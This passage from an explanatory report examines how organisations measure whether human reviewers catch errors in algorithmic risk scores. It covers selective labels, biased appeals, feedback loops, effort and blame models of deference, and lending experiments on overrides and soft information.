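In the lending example, the total number of errors did not change either, but the errors affected different people. D'Amour points out that a default hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant, and only the default appears in the records. A lender that judges the score by its defaults will therefore see an improvement, even though fifteen applicants who would have repaid were refused.

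### When the decision changes the outcome

Suppose a hotline's score flags 100 children, 60 of whom would come to harm if nobody stepped in. Staff investigate all 100 and prevent harm to 45 of the 60. The records will show 15 children harmed and 85 apparent false alarms, although only 40 of the flags were wrong. The score therefore looks less accurate the more harm staff prevent.

The hotline can avoid this by using what would have happened without an investigation as the benchmark. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this kind of benchmark, judging each bail decision by what the arrestee would do if released without cash bail. But outcomes are then missing again, because nobody observes what an investigated family would have done if left alone.

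It may also be the wrong benchmark. Staff at a hotline with few investigators would like to know which children an investigation would protect. That depends on what would happen to the same child with and without an investigation, and since only one of those can happen, even a perfect experiment wouldn't reveal it. Suppose 12% of children come to harm without an investigation and 8% with one. If investigations never cause harm, they protect 4 children in every 100. If they sometimes provoke a violent parent, they might protect 12 and harm 8. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the same argument about pretrial detention, where such quantities can't be worked out without an assumption, such as that the intervention never makes matters worse.

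### Blind second reviewers and expert panels

The file of the woman who posted a screenshot of a racist threat is complete, but moderators may still disagree about whether the platform's exception covers her post. The exception is for people who quote abuse in order to condemn it, and she never wrote that she condemned the threat. Some moderators may think her condemnation is obvious, while others may want her to have stated it.

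The benchmark for a moderator's decision has to come from people who answer the same question the moderator faced. *Judging facts, judging norms* criticises the assumption that factual labels can stand in for judgements about whether someone broke a rule. Suppose a post doesn't break the platform's rules, although its image contains hateful language. If the platform asks its experts only whether the image contains hateful language, they will say yes, and a moderator who correctly leaves the post up will be recorded as having made a mistake.

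Second reviewers should also answer the question without seeing the score or the first decision. The caterer's second reviewer could see the 14% score, so his agreement with the first officer would be weak evidence that either of them was right. A blind second reviewer avoids that influence but still makes mistakes, which distort the detection rate more than one might expect.

In the earlier example of 1,000 loan files, reviewers rejected 24 of the 100 wrong scores and 60 of the 900 right ones. Suppose the bank replaces its panel of underwriters with a single blind reviewer who matches the panel on 90% of files, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the score's or the first reviewers'. She will disagree with 90 of the wrong scores and 90 of the right ones, so half the errors she identifies will be false, because most scores are right to begin with. The first reviewers rejected about 28 of those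 180 scores, so the bank will report a detection rate of 15% instead of the 24% it would get using the panel.

If the second reviewer makes similar mistakes to the first reviewers, the measured rate can instead be too high. For example, two loan officers who both distrust seasonal income will confirm each other's mistaken refusals of applicants who rely on it.

A panel averages out some individual mistakes, but the platform then has to decide what to do when its members split. Suppose three experts review 100 posts that the score labelled "remove":

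| Experts who would keep the post | Posts | Posts the moderators kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 12 | 8 |
| Two | 10 | 5 |
| One | 8 | 2 |
| None | 70 | 5 |

Moderators caught 8 of 12 errors (67%) if a label counts as wrong only when the vote to keep the post is unanimous, 13 of 22 (59%) if a majority is enough, and 15 of 30 (50%) if one vote is enough. The platform would do better to report the 18 split posts separately than to treat a two-to-one vote as the correct answer, because a moderator who sides with the minority on such a post hasn't clearly made a mistake.

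Agreement among experts does not prove that a score was right or wrong either. Some researchers use it to fill in missing outcomes, reasoning that an applicant whom every loan officer would refuse would probably default. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) recommends learning from agreement only when there is reason to think it comes from expertise. Officers who all saw the same score may agree because of it. Counting their unanimous refusals as correct would then treat deference as evidence that the score was right.

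### Why appeals are a biased sample

Appeals provide second opinions that organisations already record, but the reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose moderators follow the score and remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 100 authors whose posts were wrongly removed, 30 appeal, as do 45 of the other 900. If the appeals team makes no mistakes, it restores 30 of 75 posts, a reversal rate of 40%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. Now suppose the platform adds a one-click appeal button, and 300 of the 900 appeal while the number of wrongly removed authors who appeal stays at 30. The reversal rate falls to 9%, although the removals are the same.

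People who appeal differ from people who don't. They know that they can, they have the time, and they expect to win. A claimant who needs money this week may borrow from his sister instead of appealing. If the score's errors fall mostly on people like him, few of those errors will be appealed.

Some errors never lead to a complaint or an appeal. Borrowers rarely complain that a bank has lent them too much. When a moderator rejects a wrong recommendation to remove a post, the author has nothing to appeal, so appeals contain only the errors that moderators missed. A platform therefore can't use reversals alone to calculate what share of wrong recommendations its moderators catch.

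A platform could correct much of this by mixing a random sample of its other decisions, including posts that moderators left up, into the appeals queue. The appeals team should not see the score or know which cases were appealed. The platform could then estimate errors from the random sample while still reviewing appeals for the people who made them.

### When decisions become training data

Organisations often treat the reviewer's decision as the right answer instead of looking for a benchmark, because it is the one thing they have for every case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports simulations in which outcomes were visible only for cases that a person had screened in, as in the records of child maltreatment hotlines. Every model trained on outcomes got worse, while a model trained only on the human decisions was unaffected.

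The score may have influenced the decisions used to check it. Suppose a benefits model flags 1,000 claims, of which 300 are fraudulent, and every refusal is recorded as fraud. If agents refuse only the 300 fraudulent claims, 30% of the flags count as correct. If the flags also persuade agents to refuse half of the 700 honest claims, 65% count as correct. If agents refuse every flagged claim, all of the flags do.

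The next model learns from these records. Many of the 350 honest people whom agents refused may have recently opened a bank account, like the man who had just left a shared home. If so, the new model will treat new accounts as stronger evidence of fraud than they are and flag more requests from people who have them. Agents who defer to it will then add more wrong refusals to the records. Fraudulent requests that the model doesn't flag and nobody checks will enter the data as honest.

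Other kinds of data have a related problem. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that arrests depend on where someone lives as well as on what they do, so a model that predicts arrests partly predicts policing. In the benefits example, the model partly predicts its own earlier output.

Deference in lending is harmful because refused applicants leave no repayment record that could show the score was wrong. If officers had followed all 200 recommendations to refuse, there would have been no repaid loans among those applicants, and updating the model only on approved borrowers would not have revealed the mistake. The 40 overrides, including the 10 that lost money, are useful to the lender because they show whether those applicants repaid.

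An organisation can limit the problem by recording why a reviewer agreed with the score. A note that the documents were forged is evidence of fraud, but a note that says only "refused after a flag" mostly shows that the case was flagged. The organisation can also set aside a random sample of cases for reviewers who never see the score, and test each new model against their decisions.

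## Why reviewers defer or resist: effort, blame, experience and display

A bank that finds its loan officers missing most wrong scores still has to find out why. An officer who never opened the caterer's contracts needs a reason to open them, or a quicker way to read them. An officer who read them, thought the score was wrong and still declined the caterer may fear the consequences if he overrides the score and she defaults. A simple economic model can describe each officer, and the two models imply different remedies.

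### When checking is worth the effort

In the effort model, a reviewer checks a score only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of her time:

share of wrong scores × chance of catching a wrong one × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a check costs $4, catches 60% of wrong scores and saves $100 each time it catches one. If 10% of scores are wrong, a check saves 0.10 × 0.60 × $100 = $6 on average, so the reviewer checks. If 5% are wrong, it saves only $3, so she follows the score without checking. A check breaks even when about 6.7% of scores are wrong.

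A more accurate score can therefore lead to more mistakes. When 10 scores in every 100 are wrong, she catches 6 and misses 4. When 5 are wrong, she misses all 5. (This assumes that a check never leads her to reject a right score.)

The better score may still be worth having. The worse score costs $800 per 100 files, half in missed errors and half in checking, while the better one costs $500, all in missed errors. The better score does harm only if the reviewer has less at stake than the organisation. If each missed error costs the bank $1,000 but only $100 of that comes out of the officer's bonus, the bank loses $4,400 per 100 files with the worse score and $5,000 with the better one. If the bank raised her share to $200, she would check even when only 5% of scores were wrong, and the bank's loss with the better score would fall to $2,400.

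### Recruiters with better and worse recommendations

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a version of this model in which the reviewer sees how confident the system is. She can accept its answer or put in effort to learn the right one. If she values that effort at a tenth of what a right decision is worth to her, she checks whenever the system's probability lies between 10% and 90%. A more precise system produces fewer probabilities in that range, so she checks less often, and final accuracy can fall before it rises again as the system approaches perfection. Dell'Acqua assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, which has the odd consequence that algorithm aversion can only improve accuracy.

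To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answer for every applicant, including those the recruiters rejected.

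He randomly assigned recruiters to receive recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, or no recommendations, and he told them how accurate theirs were. The first 12 applications were practice. The main results cover the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check:

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI right over 99% of the time |
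|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The figures for accuracy, time and clicks in the AI groups add the estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI.

As the model predicts, recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference in how many sections of each application they clicked open was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), so it is unclear how they used the extra time.

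The evidence that the extra time improved their decisions is weak. The two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point (p = 0.52). On a 10-point scale that also counts how confident each recruiter was, the gap was 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments. The safer conclusion is that recruiters did no better with the better system, even though its recommendations were right ten percentage points more often. Dell'Acqua goes further and concludes that they did better with the worse one.

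Two other results fit the effort model badly. Under the model, recruiters with no recommendation should work hardest, since they have nothing to fall back on, but those with the 75% system took 50% longer. Perhaps a doubtful recommendation takes time to reconcile with one's own impression. And if recruiters with the 85% system had stopped making an effort and followed it every time, they would have been right on 85% of applications, about ten points more than they managed. They lost accuracy because they overrode about a quarter of its recommendations, mostly wrongly. Even recruiters who knew their system was almost never wrong rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

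The 53% in the table is also hard to believe. If recruiters followed the weaker system on 53 applications in 100 and were right on 75, they must have rejected about 24 of its 25 errors. People who judged only 72% of applications correctly without help are unlikely to have caught that many, so they probably followed the system more often than the published rate.

### When an override carries extra blame

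In the blame model, the reviewer has already read the file. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) assumes that she faces a larger penalty for an error if she made it against the recommendation. A judge who releases a defendant against advice may face a public outcry if the defendant reoffends, while a judge who followed the advice can point to it. The extra penalty could also be psychological, if people feel a loss more keenly after departing from a default.

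Let q be the probability, in the reviewer's own judgement after seeing the score, that the recommendation is wrong. Suppose an error costs 1 if she followed the recommendation and 2 if she overrode it:

expected cost of following = q × 1

expected cost of overriding = (1 − q) × 2

Suppose that wrongly overriding a score is twice as bad for a reviewer as wrongly following it, and that q is the probability she gives to the score being wrong. She overrides only if q is greater than 2 × (1 − q), so q must exceed 2/3, or 67%. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad for her, and 80% if wrongly overriding is four times as bad. At a ratio of two, a reviewer who is 60% sure that a score is wrong will therefore follow it, even though she has noticed the problem and weighed it correctly.

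McLaughlin and Spiess write the same rule in terms of risk. When the recommendation is to decline, the highest risk of default an officer will accept is

cost of a wrongful refusal ÷ (cost of a wrongful refusal + cost of a default + extra cost of blame)

The caterer's bank declines loans with a default risk above 10%. That limit makes sense if a default costs the bank nine times as much as a wrongful refusal, since 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%. If blame makes a default twice as bad for the officer, his own limit drops to 1 ÷ (1 + 9 + 9), or about 5%. Suppose he concludes from the two schools' contracts that her true risk is 7%. He would approve her under the bank's rule, but because the screen shows 14%, he applies his lower limit and declines.

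A bank may blame a loan officer for only one kind of override. If he approves an applicant against the score and she defaults, the bank can see his mistake. If he refuses an applicant the score would have approved, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid. This should make him more reluctant to override a "decline" recommendation than an "approve" one.

The harm from fear of blame depends on how informative the recommendation is. In McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example, the reviewer and the algorithm each see one of two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the case is bad if the numbers add up to at least 1. With equal costs for both kinds of error, a reviewer alone gets 25% of cases wrong, and one with a recommendation and no fear of blame gets 12.5% wrong. Doubling the cost of wrongly overriding a "safe" recommendation raises the error rate only to 13.2%. Even unlimited blame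 for that mistake raises it to 18.8%, still below the 25% for a reviewer with no recommendation.

But they also prove that a recommendation can be worse than none. Suppose a loan officer correctly estimates that each of 100 applicants has a 60% chance of repaying. Without a recommendation, she approves them all (assuming both kinds of error are equally bad) and makes 40 mistakes. A recommendation to decline them gives her no new information, but it raises the chance of repayment she requires for approval to 67%, so she declines them all and makes 60 mistakes.

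Their paper is theoretical, but it is consistent with Albright's finding that a recommendation changed Kentucky judges' decisions even though the prediction behind it stayed the same. Fear of blame would explain this, but so would judges believing that the policy was an instruction.

An organisation can distinguish the effort model from the blame model by asking reviewers in confidence what they think of a score they followed. They would have no opinion if they deferred to save effort, but may say the score was wrong if they deferred to avoid blame. Making files easier to read would help only the reviewers who were saving effort.

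### Experienced and inexperienced call screeners

People who learned the job before the score existed may find it easier to check the score and be more confident about overriding it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 76 call screeners at the Allegheny child protection hotline over 28,736 calls between December 2016 and December 2019. It classed 11 as senior because they had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the tool arrived. Another 16 were junior, with at least 300 calls but none before the tool, and the remaining 49 were temporary.

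For each extra point on the 20-point score, senior screeners were 0.8 percentage points more likely to investigate a call, and junior screeners were 1.1 percentage points more likely. These figures compare calls in the same month, under the same supervisor and with similar allegations and families. The difference between the groups is small, at about 0.3 percentage points per point of score (95% interval roughly 0.04 to 0.6).

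Junior staff's decisions matched the score more closely, which may mean they deferred to it more, but there are other possible explanations. Senior staff investigated more calls at every score, by an estimated gap of almost 10 percentage points at the lowest score and about 4 at the highest. Junior staff therefore matched the score more closely mostly because they left more low-scoring calls uninvestigated. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex calls to experienced staff. The three groups' calls had almost identical average scores, but the score ignores the new allegation. If worrying calls about families with little history went mainly to senior staff, senior staff's decisions would match the score less well even if nobody deferred to it.

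Junior staff may also have learned to weigh a family's history as the model does, because they had seen its score beside every history they read. Their decisions would then match the score more often even when it wasn't displayed. Temporary staff's decisions tracked the score no more closely than those of senior staff, which also complicates any simple link between inexperience and deference.

Staff who rely more on the score should be misled more when it is wrong, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no such difference during the scoring glitch at the hotline. Among calls without a mandatory flag, an understated score went with an investigation rate that was 14 percentage points higher for senior staff, 15 for junior staff and 14 for temporary staff. However, if the score was typically off by three points, the extra reliance of junior staff would change their rate by only about one percentage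 point, which is too small for this comparison to detect.

Cheng and Chouldechova acknowledge that their study cannot show which group decided better, because they had no good measure of what happened to the children. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, where the right answers were known, near-perfect recommendations helped more experienced recruiters by 11 percentage points and less experienced recruiters by 17. The more experienced recruiters gained slightly more from the weakest system, but the uncertainty around both comparisons is large.

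### Showing a yes or no instead of a probability

Reviewers also respond to how the screen presents a score. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited about 150 American loan officers, underwriters and processors, of whom 149 finished, with an average of 12 years in the field. Each judged 50 past applications to the lender Home Credit, whose repayment records were available, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. Everyone used five displays for ten applications each, in random order:

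| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability is above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the probability is above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the probability is above 70% | 66.6% |

Replacing the probability with a yes-or-no signal with a 50% cutoff raised accuracy by 4 percentage points (95% interval about 0.7 to 7.3), and participants decided about 7% faster. The accuracy gain falls to 2.9 points when comparing decisions on the same applications. Signals with cutoffs of 30% and 70% brought no such gain, so simplicity alone can't explain the improvement.

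Hiding some of a model's information from a reviewer can help. Suppose a loan officer reads an application and puts the chance of repayment at 35%, while the model puts it at 55%. He averages the two to get 45% and refuses. This is a mistake because the model has already used everything he read, so averaging counts the same facts twice. If he learns only that the model's estimate is above 50%, and that such applicants repay 80% of the time on average, his average becomes 57.5% and he approves. He no longer knows that the case was close, so he can't use that as a reason to follow his own opinion.

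The same yes-or-no signal can mislead the reviewer about a clear case. If his own estimate is 15% and the model's is 95%, the full probability brings him to 55% and he approves, but the yes-or-no signal brings him only to 47.5% and he refuses. Whether the simpler display helps overall depends on how many applicants are close calls and how many are clear cases. In the experiment, participants did give their own reading too much weight, a mistake researchers have also reported among radiologists, and the gains on close calls outweighed the losses on clear cases.

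This worked because the participants knew nothing useful that the model didn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong gave the model every detail on the simplified application, and the specialists' own estimates did not improve predictions of repayment beyond the model's score. Following the model every time would have given the right decision on 82% of applications. Even with the best display, the reviewers were right about 8 percentage points less often.

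The caterer's officer is in a different position because he has seen her contracts. Suppose they halve her risk of default from 14% to 7%, below the bank's limit of 10%. The same contracts would lower another applicant's risk from 60% to only 30%. An officer who sees the scores can approve the first applicant and refuse the second. If he sees only "decline" for both, and such applicants have an average risk of 30%, he will put both at 15% and refuse both.

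McLaughlin and Spiess would withhold the recommendation when the algorithm is unsure, so that a reviewer with extra information can act on it without fear of blame. Dreyfuss and Hoong instead turn these doubtful cases into a firm yes or no, to keep reviewers who lack such information from trusting their own judgment too much. To choose between these approaches, a bank should find out whether its officers' own estimates predict repayment among applicants with the same score. If they do, hiding the score behind a yes or no wastes some of the officers' knowledge.

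The 4-point gain is also in total accuracy, not in catching errors. Without extra knowledge, the specialists could spot a wrong score only by luck or because a probability near 50% marked it as doubtful. The yes-or-no signal removes that clue. A simpler display also doesn't seem to help in every setting. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit when online participants checked facts.

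The experiment also offers a way to tell whether reviewers are avoiding blame. Participants gave a percentage for each applicant as well as a decision, and most approved above 50% and refused below it, as expected when either kind of error cost them 10 cents. A bank could ask its officers for the same two answers. Officers who approve at 50% when the score favors approval, but require 67% when it favors declining, are protecting themselves from blame.

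### First judgments, written reasons and explanations

Under the effort model, the obvious remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the score. By then they have done most of the work of reading the file, so comparing their answer with the score takes little extra effort. But the bank has to pay for that reading on every file. In the earlier example with 5% wrong scores, a $4 reading prevents an average of $3 in losses if each error costs $100, and $30 if each costs $1,000.

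The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Fogliato and colleagues, described earlier, gave mixed evidence on whether asking reviewers for an early judgment changes their final decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with lending professionals. For a random 90% of applications, they asked participants for an estimate both before and after seeing all the information, and for the rest only afterwards. Asking early made no systematic difference to decisions or final estimates. But the comparison group was small, and by a rough calculation the study could have missed an effect on accuracy of up to 4 percentage points. Participants who were asked for an early estimate on most applications may also have formed one out of habit on the rest.

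Having an officer judge a case before seeing the score does less to address concerns about blame, because he still has to defend an override. Recording that judgment might help him, since it would show that he had reached a different conclusion independently. It would also make it harder for him to blame a wrong score that he had followed against his own judgment.

Requiring written reasons for overrides makes every override cost something, even a correct one. If an error costs the reviewer L and writing the reason costs her f, she overrides only when

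q > ½ + f ÷ 2L

If writing up an override takes $4 of the reviewer's time and $100 is at stake, the threshold for overriding rises from 50% to 52% confidence that the score is wrong. If she bears only $10 of the loss, it rises to 70%, and if she bears $4 or less, she never gains by overriding, even when she is certain. In the blame model, by contrast, a reviewer who is certain always overrides. A few minutes of paperwork can therefore prevent good overrides that fear of blame would not, particularly among staff who lose nothing when a case goes wrong.

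None of the studies above tested written reasons directly. The closest field evidence comes from Allegheny, where leaving a flagged call uninvestigated required a supervisor's approval. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data, about 37% of flagged calls still went uninvestigated, so overrides were common despite the extra step, though nobody knows how many more there would have been without the rule. Written reasons can also teach the bank which kinds of override tend to be right, a benefit the formula leaves out. The bank could keep that benefit and remove the bias by asking for an equally long reason when the reviewer agrees with the score. Agreeing and overriding would then take the same effort, and the threshold would return to 50%.

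In the effort model, explaining a score can make the officer more or less likely to check it. If the explanation points her to a figure she can verify, it might cut the cost of a check from $4 to $2, which would make checking worthwhile even if only 5% of scores were wrong. But an explanation that merely sounds convincing might persuade her that 5% of scores are wrong when 10% are, and she would stop checking.

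In the experiments by Schemmer and colleagues and in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations helped people follow right advice more than they helped them reject wrong advice. A lender's staff would have a file to check the explanation against, but the participants in these experiments did not. If the screen showed that the model had used an annual income of £9,000 for the caterer, an officer could compare that figure with her bank statements and see that the software had counted only her winter income. If it showed only that income was the most important factor, he would have nothing to compare.

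## Lending

A loan officer can disagree with a score without reversing its recommendation. Suppose a bank's software recommends lending a florist £15,000 at 9% over three years. An officer who doubts her accounts may approve only £5,000, charge 12% or ask for the money back within a year. If the bank counts only approvals and refusals, each of these decisions looks like agreement.

### What officers can change

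Lenders differ in which parts of a loan decision they leave to people. At BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, a committee in each branch approves or refuses the loan and sets its size and repayment period, while headquarters sets the interest rate. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, report that committees working without a score refused only 0.3% of the applications they decided. Loan officers had already dropped weak applicants and advised risky ones to ask for less. The committees still changed the amounts by $266 on average, or 17% of the average request, which a study that counted only refusals would miss.

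Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang whose officers also control the interest rate. That control can lead to worse results. They cite a study of car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in which human underwriters did worse than automated ones partly because they underpriced loans to win customers.

### What an override log should contain

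In credit departments, approving an applicant whose score falls below the cutoff is a low-side override, and refusing one whose score meets it is a high-side override. Lenders should log the two separately, because only low-side overrides produce a repayment record. They should also record the score the officer saw, since a later recalculation may give a different result, as it did in Allegheny County.

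The Zhejiang lender's records are unusually detailed. Its AI system recommends an amount, a rate and a term even when it recommends refusal, so each loan has two full sets of terms to compare. The officer must also write a report giving the reasons for the decision and any new information about the applicant. But the company says Chinese privacy law forbids it to keep information about rejected applicants, so half of the log is missing.

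Even with good records, the measured size of overrides depends on the averaging method. For each loan, Chen and colleagues divided the difference between the officer's amount and the AI's by the AI's amount. By that measure, officers lent on average 213% more than the AI recommended. Yet the average loan was 161,846 yuan, only 27% above the AI's average of 126,947. The first figure is probably so large because the AI recommended very little for many borrowers. An officer who approves 100,000 yuan where the AI suggested 20,000 counts as a 400% increase, while one who cuts 200,000 to 100,000 counts as only a 50% decrease.

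Logs miss some departures from the score because a loan officer can change the score itself. Paravisini and Schoar cite work by Berg, Puri and Rocholl in which officers who were paid per loan and had to follow a scoring model distorted the information they entered. A bank with this problem would record complete agreement between its officers and its scores.

### Committees that expected a score

Paravisini and Schoar ran a randomised trial in eight BancaMia branches over four months, beginning in late 2010. The bank's customers rarely have audited accounts, so loan officers collect the figures themselves, for example by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. A consulting firm had built a model to predict default from this information, which included the officer's ratings of how organised the business seemed. The score was therefore based only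 on information already in the committee's file.

When a committee began to discuss an application, a research assistant in the room used a random number generator to decide whether and when the members would see the score. They saw no score for 335 applications and saw it from the start for 563. For the remaining 524, they first made a provisional decision, knowing that they would see the score straight afterwards and could then change their minds.

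Without a score, committees reached a decision on 89% of applications. They referred the rest to a regional manager or sent the loan officer back for more information, both of which took up the bank's time. With a score, they reached a decision 4.6 percentage points more often (95% interval about 1 to 8) and spent 0.76 minutes longer on each application, on top of an average of 4.7 minutes. If the committees had used the score to avoid reading the file, they would probably have spent less time on it.

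Most of this change appeared in the provisional decisions, before anyone saw a score. Committees expecting a score made a decision 3.9 points more often than those that would never get one, and the gap grew to 5.2 points after they saw it. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that about 75% of the effect came from anticipation. Each estimate has a standard error of almost 2 points, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

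After seeing the score, committees revised only 8 of 523 provisional decisions. They approved seven applications that they had meant to refer to the manager and referred one that they had meant to approve. No committee switched between approval and refusal. The average approved amount barely changed.

Paravisini and Schoar think the score gave committee members a reason to use what they already knew, perhaps because it would soon let others judge their decision or help them defend it. Pay did not depend on the score, and Paravisini and Schoar could not identify the exact motive. Members may also find it easier to commit to a provisional decision than to a final one, which would inflate the effect of anticipating the score.

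Expecting a score may change reviewers' behaviour more than how high or low the score is. If a bank's only test is to hide the score on a random half of its files, it can't tell these two effects apart.

The trial also shows that a comparison group can quickly lose its value. In the first month, committees with a score were about 8 percentage points more likely to reach a decision than those without. By the third month, committees without a score had caught up. Paravisini and Schoar believe that members had learned to work out the score from the file.

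The evidence that the scores improved lending is weaker. In the randomised comparison, loans decided with a score were 1.6 points less likely to default within a year, with a standard error of 2 points. Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones and found a 1.2-point fall in defaults, significant only at the 10% level. Neither comparison shows whether committees noticed when scores were wrong.

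### Trade creditors with a slider

Instead of giving lenders a score, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, made it easier for them to depart from one. The lenders were 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later, an arrangement called trade credit. All of them used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts which customers will pay late and recommends a credit line for each. (Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.)

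The researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider that started at the recommended credit line, with instructions to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation but could also lend more or less than the recommended amount. Compared with the period before the slider was introduced, departures from the recommended line grew 18% more among lenders who had it than among those who didn't.

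Lenders probably agreed with the model in some of the earlier cases because it was convenient, and they had views about their customers that they couldn't easily apply to a fixed number. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the slider from that of its instructions. A message inviting people to use their expertise may be enough to make them depart from the model, even if they have no expertise.

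Customers of lenders with the slider later had better payment records and credit scores. The payment records are stronger evidence, since a later credit score is only another prediction. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private companies that publish no accounts and have no social media presence. For all other customers, the extra discretion from the slider made no clear difference.

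When several suppliers competed for a customer, lenders with the slider took on worse credit risks but saw larger increases in future orders. The model predicted only late payment, while the suppliers also wanted sales, so some of their departures from the model may have been worth the risk.

### Valuing overrides in profit

The Zhejiang lender used human experts alone until 2020 and AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought people back, partly because regulators had capped interest rates, which made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables about each applicant to make its recommendation. The company assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides.

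Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. Officers charged less than the AI recommended (14.5% against 18.2%) and gave borrowers longer to repay (about 25 months against 17). The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the AI's terms would have earned 12,109. They conclude that officers added value on average, although by the same estimate the officers reduced it on 43% of loans.

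The estimate depends heavily on what borrowers would have done with a smaller credit limit. Chen and colleagues assume that someone who used half of a large limit would also have used half of a small one. In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 and the company earned 5,933. Under the AI's limit, he would have drawn 50,000 and the company would have earned 3,491, so they attribute the difference of 2,442 yuan to the officer's decision.

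But the AI's limit would have covered everything he borrowed. If he had drawn the same 100,000 yuan at the AI's higher rate, the company would have earned 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost it 1,049 yuan. Chen and colleagues consider this alternative unrealistic because borrowers with larger limits borrowed more in their data. That pattern could also arise if officers gave larger limits to people who had said they needed more money.

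Most borrowers repay, so a method that assumes people borrow in proportion to their credit limit will usually show higher earnings when an officer raises the limit. Consistent with this, the officers' loans earned an average of about 8.1 yuan per 100 yuan of credit limit, while the AI's terms would have earned about 9.5. The officers' advantage therefore came from lending more, which is worth less to a company that has other borrowers waiting.

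The method is even less suited to judging refusals. When the AI recommended refusal, Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the average rate, but they calculate the repayments from the original borrower's record. Suppose the AI recommends refusal, with a fallback amount of 50,000 yuan, but an officer lends 100,000 and the borrower repays nothing. The calculation records a loss of 100,000 yuan for the officer and 50,000 for the AI, even though the AI advised against the loan. The 1,044-yuan average is therefore a poor guide to whether officers were right to overrule refusals.

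### Soft information as a reason to override

The best reason for an officer to override a good model is soft information, which is what she knows about a case that is hard to record as data. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that a machine learning model was much better than loan officers at processing recorded figures. Officers could use only a few of the useful figures and focused on striking signals, such as a large jump in cash flow. But they used these signals to decide where to ask questions.

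Researchers can rarely see the answers to those questions. In a conference discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, Liu observed that researchers have usually relied on indirect measures, such as the distance between borrower and lender. Chen and colleagues instead had the officers' written reports. Research assistants sorted 2,000 of them by topic, and a language model trained on their labels sorted the rest. The table shows how the estimated gain from the officer's decision, as a percentage of the amount borrowed, differed when a report mentioned each topic. It also shows the difference under other circumstances that Chen and colleagues expected to make officers' decisions worse.

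| | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report is among the longest quarter | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Mentions family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Mentions business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
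| Application came from a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer was behind colleagues that day | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest hours of the day | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Next to a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

All the soft-information results for the full year are positive, which is consistent with officers learning something useful. But officers wrote these reports to justify their decisions, and an officer who doubles the AI's recommended amount has more to explain than one who accepts it. The profit calculation also tends to produce higher profits for larger amounts, whether or not the explanation is sound. When Chen and colleagues assumed instead that borrowers would have drawn the same sum up to the AI's limit, the results for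 long reports, family support and business prospects were no longer statistically significant.

The result for lawsuits and odd cash flow held up in every check, though sometimes only at the 10% significance level. It is also the most plausible result. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because he was renovating his family home, and that the work was now finished. The AI had data on the debts but perhaps not on the reason for them. In a case like this, the officer only has to know that one of the model's inputs means something different for this borrower; she doesn't have to be better than the model at predicting default in general.

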